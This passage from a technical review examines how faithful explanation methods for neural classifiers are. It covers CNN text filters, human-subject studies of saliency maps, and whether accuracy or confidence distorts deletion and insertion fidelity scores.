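They also split the value of an n-gram into one number per word, since a filter multiplies each word vector by the block of weights for that word's position and adds up the results. For one filter, "still working perfect" scores $1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42$. The highest-scoring words for the three positions are "saves", "delight" and "invaluable", which together would score 9.0. On the product reviews, the best n-grams that occurred scored 30% less on average than the best possible combinations. A word that never appears beside other high-scoring words can have an essentially random score, since it rarely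 affects the result in training. These random scores could affect a deletion test, because removing a word joins its neighbours into n-grams that may never occur in real text.

A single filter can also detect several unrelated kinds of phrase. For one filter trained on business reviews, 83% of the n-grams above the threshold resembled "was super intriguing", and the other 17% began with phrases like "go wrong". In these reviews, "go wrong" mostly came from "can't go wrong", so the filter had learned to associate it with praise. Someone who saw only the larger group and labelled the filter "praise" would not expect it to respond to a complaint that things go wrong.

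Other words matter because they keep an n-gram from getting a filter's highest score. One filter gives "is surprisingly good" 9.42 but "is not good" only 1.70, since "not" scores −3.40 in the position where "surprisingly" scores 4.32. If the highest-scoring n-gram in a review scores 3.0, "is not good" contributes nothing through this filter. But if we replace the vector for "not" with zeros, the phrase scores $2.3 + 2.8 = 5.1$, and the filter's value rises from 3.0 to 5.1. A list of contributions would omit "not" even though removing it has a large effect, so Jacovi and colleagues suggest marking such negated phrases separately.

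### Documents made of shuffled sentences

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested explanation methods on text without asking people which words mattered. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents, and ran the classifier on each one. If the classifier classifies a hybrid document as positive, an explanation method scores a hit when its top word comes from a positive review.

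One of the classifiers was a CNN with filters five words wide and a single linear layer after max pooling, so the exact decomposition applies to it. Shuffling sentences is also a mild change for this network, because max pooling ignores an n-gram's position and only the n-grams that cross sentence boundaries change.

The table shows the share of hits for the CNN. LIMSSE, the researchers' own variant of LIME, runs the classifier on 3,000 short pieces of the text.

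| Method | Business reviews (2 classes) | Newsgroup posts (20 topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 66% | 21% |
| Omitting one word at a time | 61% | 82% |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 68% | 79% |
| Gradient times input | 86% | 89% |
| LRP | 86% | 89% |
| LIMSSE | 91% | 89% |
| Gradient times input, for the class probability | 95% | 81% |

Omitting single words did worse than picking a word at random on the business reviews, and with about 7,550 documents the difference is too large to be chance. Redundancy is probably part of the reason. When ten sentences contain several words of praise and one is deleted, another word can still support the same prediction, as "too slow" does in the example above. But redundancy would only explain a result close to random, not one below it.

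Gradient times input and LRP are practically equivalent on this CNN. Apart from constants, both give each word's exact contribution to the class score, yet they missed on 14% of the business reviews. Exact methods can miss because a favourable review may contain a critical sentence, so the label of the source document does not always show what each word contributes.

It can also miss because a classifier's answer depends on the difference between the class scores. A phrase that adds 3 points to both "positive" and "negative" could top the list for "positive" without affecting the answer. An exact explanation of one class's score can therefore look worse than an approximate explanation of the class probability, which takes both scores into account. Explaining the probability instead of the score raised gradient times input to 95% on the business reviews but lowered it from 89% to 81% on the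 newsgroup posts.

Poerner and colleagues had a reason not to treat human judgement as the standard. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier has probably learned to associate the name with that topic. One explanation method marked the name as relevant, but a human annotator did not. Scoring the method against the annotator would penalize it for what may be a correct finding.

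### Nine methods and three human tasks

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did use human judges, to find out how well explanations serve people. Their CNN has an extra hidden layer, so the contributions of its filters are no longer unique. For example, if a hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(\hat c_1 + \hat c_2 - 3)$ and both filter values are 2, the unit outputs 1. Switching off either filter reduces this to 0, so the whole output can be attributed to either filter.

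They compared two new methods with LIME, two random baselines, and word and n-gram versions of LRP and DeepLIFT. The first, Grad-CAM-Text, multiplies each filter value by the positive part of the class score's derivative with respect to that value. With a single linear layer, these products would equal the exact positive contributions. The second trains decision trees to imitate the layers after pooling, then reports the n-grams that the trees checked.

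The classifiers sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into computer science, mathematics and physics. For each text, people saw the top three fragments for the prediction, or fewer if the trees reported fewer. The three tasks were:

- **Choose the better model.** People saw the same text with the evidence of two CNNs that predicted the same class, and chose the more reasonable CNN.
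- **Guess the prediction.** They saw only the evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the class.
- **Guess the true class.** They saw an uncertain prediction, its probabilities, and the evidence for and against it, but not the text.

A correct choice scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unconfident, and a wrong choice scored −1 or −0.5. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Three online workers answered each question about the Amazon reviews, and one person who had a relevant degree or was in postgraduate study answered each question about the abstracts.

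For the task in which people chose between two models, the researchers trained a second, worse CNN on each dataset. For the Amazon reviews, they stopped training after one epoch instead of eight, which lowered the macro-F1 from 0.90 to 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the classes.) For the abstracts, they trained the second CNN on one narrow subfield per class, such as quantum physics for physics. Its macro-F1 on the full range of topics was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the first CNN.

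| Method | Better model: Amazon | Better model: arXiv | Prediction: Amazon | Prediction: arXiv | True class: Amazon | True class: arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
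| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

No method reliably helped people choose the better model. On the Amazon reviews, none was significantly better than the random baselines, and the workers hardly agreed with one another. On the abstracts, the n-gram version of LRP scored 0.12, but random fragments, which contain no information about either model, scored −0.11 and −0.12, so chance can produce a score that far from zero. There may be a small real effect on the 50 abstracts that both CNNs classified correctly, where the n-gram versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22.

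The explanations may have been faithful despite these low scores. The two CNNs agreed on every text in the test, and may often have done so for similar reasons. Faithful explanations would then look similar too, giving people little basis for choosing between them.

A high score wouldn't have proved fidelity either, because the right answer in this task is whichever CNN has the higher test accuracy. A method could highlight more words of praise from a dictionary when a CNN was more confident, regardless of which words the CNN used. The fully trained CNN would probably be more confident on most reviews, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that people prefer explanations with more evidence. This method could therefore score well without identifying any word that either CNN used. A faithful method could score poorly if it showed that the better CNN relied on a surname like "Kolstad".

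LIME did much better when people had to guess the prediction, even on misclassified texts, where it scored 0.64 on both datasets. This task depends on the model's output instead of the label, but as with L2X's ten words, people can guess the output from words that didn't affect it. The decision trees also did well, although they reproduced the Amazon CNN's predictions with a macro-F1 of only 0.85.

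The way explanations were presented made a large difference. The n-gram version of LRP adds up the same relevance scores as the word version, so the underlying scores are equally faithful, but it displays longer fragments. Its score for guessing the prediction was 0.26 on the reviews and 0.44 on the abstracts, compared with 0.13 and 0.26 for the word version. On the abstracts, even random n-grams beat single words from LRP and DeepLIFT, presumably because a few neighbouring words indicate a topic better than one word does.

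When people guessed the true class, they mostly followed the CNN. Shown random words from the Amazon reviews, they scored 0.53 on correctly classified texts and −0.43 on misclassified ones, and the other methods showed a similar split. A few explanations did help people overrule the CNN. For one computer science abstract, the CNN favoured physics, and LRP's evidence included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". These phrases were useful because they justified "physics" poorly, and the reader recognized them as computer science and answered correctly.

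### Predicting an image classifier

People can also learn from explanations and then predict the classifier's output on new inputs without seeing any. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants for experiments of this kind with images and analysed data from 723 of them in the three main experiments. Each person went through three training sessions, each showing five images with the classifier's predictions and usually saliency maps. After each session, they predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage prevents them from revealing the answer.

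The classifiers were an Inception-V1 that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, a network that distinguished two families of leaves, and a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animals, the classifiers had misclassified half the images shown, so people who named the actual animal would match the classifier's answer only half the time. Utility in the table is roughly the average accuracy of people trained with maps divided by that of people trained without them.

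| Training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps (average accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map that ignores the classifier (utility) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

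Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's ability to predict the biased Inception-V1's outputs. The gradient, SmoothGrad and IG significantly improved people's predictions for the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

Utility makes the difference between the first two tasks look larger than it is, because people who already predict 75.2% of the answers correctly can't improve by more than a factor of 1.33. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models instead of people as the predictors, divides the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain. By that measure, Grad-CAM achieved 54% of the possible improvement for huskies and wolves, and the gradient 39% for the leaves.

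Colin and colleagues then compared each method's utility with its deletion score, a common measure of faithfulness. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. They warn that improving faithfulness scores may make explanations less useful. However, the comparison covers only six methods, and Tomsett and colleagues showed that deletion scores are unreliable measures of fidelity. The result is enough to reject the deletion score as a substitute for testing explanations with people, but it doesn't show that fidelity itself is unhelpful.

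Colin and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure with foxes. A map can show that the classifier used the ears without showing whether their shape, colour or texture mattered. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, although this pattern is based on only three pairs of classes. Because maps have this limitation, Fel (2024) turns to concept explanations in *Sparks of Explainability*, and *VisionLogic* (2025) adapts the training and testing procedure to compare such explanations.

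In a more direct test, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the correctness of the explanations in advance. They gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, in an artificial task of classifying time series where prior knowledge couldn't help. Not every difference in correctness led to a difference in understanding. A human study can therefore fail to distinguish two explanation methods even when one is more faithful, which is another reason to interpret the near-zero scores for choosing the better CNN cautiously.

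*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a pilot study with 33 people. Its explanations attribute a bird classifier's decision to separate image regions, and the classifier processes each region in isolation so that the rest of the image can't affect the result. Participants predicted a classifier's decisions most accurately with these explanations. But two of the three competing explanations came from other classifiers that use parts differently, so people may have done better partly because this classifier was easier to predict.

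## Whether more accurate classifiers get more faithful explanations

Researchers have measured accuracy and explanation quality across many networks without finding a consistent relation between them. Accuracy can't affect fidelity directly. Giving a random fifth of the test images wrong labels lowers an accuracy of 80% to about 64%, but it doesn't change the network, its saliency maps or their fidelity. If explanations do improve with accuracy, the reason must be something else that changes with it, such as the network's learned features or its confidence.

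### Ninety stages of training

Göller and colleagues trained three CNN architectures from scratch on each of three 80-class subsets of ImageNet. VGG16 is a plain sequence of layers, ResNet50 adds skip connections, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer CNN that borrows some design features from transformers. They saved each network at ten stages of training, which gave them 90 models with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

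They explained each model with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, a method that splits the activations of the last convolutional layer into concepts and estimates how much each concept affects the prediction. One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, removes sets $S$ of features from an input $x$ and compares the combined importance of each set with the change in the output $f$:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S} e_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big).$$

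Here $e_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input without the features in $S$. For CRAFT they also used two removal scores. The first measures how far the output falls as they remove the most important concepts, and the second is a version of ROAR that removes concepts instead of pixels. The table shows how the measures changed as accuracy rose.

| Measure | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
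|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, both methods | No consistent trend | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
| Two removal scores, CRAFT | No significant change | Better | Better |
| Smooth randomization test, CRAFT | No clear trend | Worse | Worse |
| Stability under small input changes, Grad-CAM | Much worse | Much worse | Slightly worse, late in training |
| Stability under small input changes, CRAFT | Almost constant | No clear trend | Worse |

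In their results section, Göller and colleagues report that sensitivity to small input changes rose in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny as training progressed, and that correctness, their term for how much an explanation depends on the learned weights, got worse. They write in the abstract that sensitivity fell and add in the introduction that correctness improved, but the results section is more reliable because it describes the measurements themselves. They may have confused a comparison between networks with a trend during training. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the most stable Grad-CAM maps and the best average randomization score of the three networks, but neither improved as its accuracy rose.

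The loss of stability doesn't necessarily mean the explanations became less faithful. A barely trained network may respond similarly to every photograph, and a faithful map of it would then hardly change from one photograph to the next.

The improvement in the removal scores is also hard to interpret. The 90 models come from only nine training runs, so they aren't independent observations, and the more accurate models have always trained for longer. Göller and colleagues also averaged their scores over test images without separating correct predictions from mistakes. Suppose a method scores 0.6 on every correct prediction and 0.4 on every mistake, at all stages of training. Its average would rise from 0.42 at 10% accuracy to 0.56 at 80%, although it explained neither kind of prediction any better.

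Explanations can keep changing after a classifier's accuracy levels off. Göller and colleagues cite a study by Terzieva and colleagues in which attributions from Grad-CAM and LRP became stable later in training than accuracy did. The late changes could be errors in the attributions, or the network could still have been changing how it reached the same answers.

### Scores that follow confidence

Networks usually become more confident as they train, and this alone can raise a removal score, because removing features can't lower the predicted class's probability by more than its starting value. If removing the top concepts halves the probability, a starting value of 0.2 falls by 0.1 and a starting value of 0.9 falls by 0.45. The more confident network therefore gets the better score for an equally good explanation.

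This problem affects faithfulness correlation less. Shanklin and colleagues note that most criteria average their results over the altered inputs, while some correlate predicted with observed changes. Doubling every observed change doubles the average fall but doesn't change the correlation. Higher confidence could therefore explain why the removal scores for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny rose while faithfulness correlation showed no trend.

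VGG16 doesn't fit this account so easily, because its accuracy also rose but its removal scores didn't. Göller and colleagues don't report the models' confidence, so we can't tell whether VGG16's differed from the others'. Another possible reason is that the standard VGG16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolution, while ResNet50 has only an averaging step and one linear layer. The extra layers may make it harder to estimate a concept's effect with CRAFT.

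In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) measured the influence of confidence directly. They applied nine explanation methods to 12 CNNs. Five were ordinary ImageNet networks, and five had the same architectures but were trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. The other two were ResNet-50s trained on both kinds of image. The table gives each network's ImageNet accuracy and its average confidence on images that both versions classified correctly.

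| Architecture | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 39.8% | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 50.9% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 50.4% | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 56.3% | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 66.1% | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The deletion and insertion scores were areas under the probability curve, so a good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Adversarially trained networks always did better on deletion, and ordinary networks always did better on insertion. The rank correlation between a network's average confidence and its average deletion area was 0.88. For individual images, across all networks and methods, it was 0.78.

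Two versions of GoogLeNet show how a model's confidence can change its deletion and insertion scores even if the maps rank the pixels equally well. One version starts with a probability of 0.78 and the other with 0.49. If the probability falls in a straight line to zero during deletion, the areas under the curves are half of these values, 0.39 and about 0.25. A smaller area is better in deletion, so the less confident version appears to have the better map. If the probability rises in a straight line from zero to the same values during insertion, the areas are the same, but a larger area is better, so the more confident version appears to have the better map.

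Insertion scores also rose strongly with accuracy in this study, but the more accurate networks were more confident too, so the higher scores don't establish that their explanations were more faithful. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using insertion or deletion to compare networks whose confidence differs.

The other two measures check whether a map highlights the labelled object, and neither rose with accuracy. This is weak evidence about fidelity, since a network can be accurate without relying on the object. No CNN was best on all of ordinary accuracy, accuracy on adversarial images and explanation scores. ResNet-50 had the best average rank across the four explanation measures, although DenseNet-161 was more accurate. However, these ranks include the two scores that depend on confidence.

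### Different networks, different methods

In one industrial study, the least accurate network had the best explanations. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to classify wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer failed. They applied Grad-CAM to two CNNs and to Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid of features. For ViT-Tiny, a transformer without such a grid, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes.

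They also tried random pixel orders and RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives high scores to the parts that are visible when the class probability is high. The table shows the deletion areas, where lower is better. The second column averages three training runs per network, and the last three columns use one run each.

| Network | Macro-F1 | Own method | Own method, images all four got right | Random order | RISE |
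|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.508 | 0.130 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.480 | 0.093 |

When each network is explained with its own method, the deletion ranking is the exact reverse of the accuracy ranking. One possible reason is that a weak classifier relies on a few compact features, which are easier to locate. To check this, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on the 140 of 198 images that all four networks classified correctly. The differences remained, so they concluded that accuracy doesn't explain them.

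This check isn't enough to support that conclusion. Two networks can both classify an image correctly, one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.99, so the filter doesn't make their confidence equal. It also doesn't change how a network reaches its correct answers, and ViT-Tiny may still reach them in a simpler way.

The random orders are better evidence that confidence isn't the cause. They gave similar areas for all four networks, from 0.475 to 0.508, so the probability didn't simply start lower or fall faster in ViT-Tiny. On that same trained network, Attention Rollout beat random order by 0.26, while Grad-CAM was about as good as random order on the two CNNs.

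The explanation method accounts for most of the difference. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, its deletion area rose to 0.492, about the same as for a random deletion order. With RISE, the areas for all four networks were between 0.091 and 0.130. If ViT-Tiny were much easier to explain, it should have kept a clear lead with RISE.

RISE has an advantage in this test because both it and the deletion test remove pixels by setting them to zero. The choice of replacement strongly affected the other methods. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead, ViT-Tiny's deletion area rose to 0.693, and ResNet18 had the best result, 0.559.

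The order changed again on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products with and without defects. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate network and had the worst deletion result (0.770), but DenseNet121, the most accurate, ranked only third on deletion (0.671). Each network was trained only once on this dataset, so the exact order may not be stable, but the results give no reason to expect fidelity to rise or fall with accuracy in general.

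### Measures that disagree

How explanation methods rank can depend on the measure used, even on the same networks. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 measures on images, 3D volumes and point clouds. Eleven of the measures are meant to assess faithfulness. On images, Guided Backpropagation came first of the 17 methods by faithfulness correlation and last by ROAD. A version of LRP for transformers came first by ROAD and last by sufficiency.

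For ResNet50, the ranks that different faithfulness measures gave a method had an average standard deviation of 3.35. Random ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4, since 14 of the methods work on CNNs. The measures disagreed about as much for the other image networks. On images, their ranks for Expected Gradients, a relative of IG that uses many baselines, agreed significantly better than random ranks in all nine combinations of network and dataset, while their ranks for occlusion did so in none.

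Confidence can't be the main cause of this disagreement, because all the methods explain the same networks. The measures seem to assess different things, so one can rise with accuracy while another doesn't, as Göller and colleagues found for CRAFT. Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting how much they disagree. That protects against choosing one convenient measure, but averaging 11 ranks doesn't help if several measures share a flaw.

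LATEC doesn't relate its scores to accuracy, but it shows that most explanation methods rank similarly across architectures. Grad-CAM and its relatives are among the exceptions, so the results of an architecture comparison that uses only Grad-CAM may reflect the method more than the networks.

### Units that people can understand

More accurate networks might still be easier to explain if their internal features were closer to human concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine networks, with ImageNet accuracies from about 60% to 85%. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it more.

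People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, regardless of the network's accuracy. With synthetic feature visualizations as examples, they did worse on the more accurate networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, although the largest had 89 million weights, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating ones in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, people did much worse, and with synthetic examples their accuracy was close to chance.

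A later check raises doubts about small differences between the networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. The ResNet-50 originally scored higher, at 83% to the transformer's 80%, but after subtracting these baselines, the transformer is ahead by about 26 points to 23.

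The same researchers then asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. Across six vision transformers, the results didn't correlate with how well the models performed on other tasks. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

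*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found some evidence for such a relation using automated measures of how clear and distinct a unit's concept is. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower, but so did vision transformers. All these studies measure or estimate how well people can understand a unit. They don't test whether a saliency map is faithful, so they are relevant to fidelity only if clearer units also make a network easier for explanation methods to describe.

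### Telling the causes apart

A fidelity score could rise with accuracy because the explanation method describes more accurate networks better, because those networks are easier for any method to describe, or because the networks' confidence affects the fidelity measure. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by applying several explanation methods to every network and repeating the test after making the networks equally confident.

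| Cause of the rise | Other explanation methods | After matching confidence |
|---|---|---|
| This method suits the accurate networks | Improve less or not at all | The rise remains |
| The accurate networks are easier to explain | Improve too | The rise remains |
| The measure responds to confidence | Improve too | The rise disappears |

Some networks are easier to explain with a saliency map than others. For the score $S = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, importance scores of 1 and 1 correctly predict the effect of removing either input or both. For $S = x_1x_2$ at the same point, removing either input lowers the score by 1, and so does removing both. No pair of importance scores can predict all three results, because each would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. If training made a network's features interact less, every method that adds up separate contributions could give more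 faithful explanations.

Dividing all of a network's class scores by the same number greater than 1 lowers its confidence without retraining. This changes neither the network's answers nor the order of the pixels in a gradient map of the class score.

Suppose there are two classes, their scores differ by 4, and removing the top pixels halves the difference. The probability of the predicted class falls from 98% to 88%. If we first divide the scores by 4, it falls from 73% to 62%. The second version gets a better deletion result because less probability remains, although the network relies on the same pixels in both. Dividing by the starting probability doesn't fully correct this, since the relative falls are still 10% and 15%. Comparisons are safer if we adjust the class scores until the networks have similar confidence on the same images, and include a random pixel order for each network.

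The experiment also needs networks that differ in accuracy for reasons other than training time. Some could train on fewer images and others on partly wrong labels, with several runs at each level of accuracy. A useful comparison is a Rashomon set, which *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best loss $L^*$:

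$$\{f : L(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)L^*\}.$$

If the best loss is 0.40 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, every model with a loss of at most 0.42 belongs to the set. If fidelity varies as much among these models as it does between accurate and inaccurate ones, accuracy is a poor predictor of fidelity.

At least one measure should have a known correct answer. Zhou and colleagues tracked attribution to planted features during training, but the network's use of those features changed along with its accuracy. The four-photograph arrangement of Rao and colleagues avoids this problem for Grad-CAM, because attribution to the three disconnected photographs is equally wrong at 10% and 80% accuracy. The share of attribution on those photographs also doesn't change when we divide the class scores by a positive constant.
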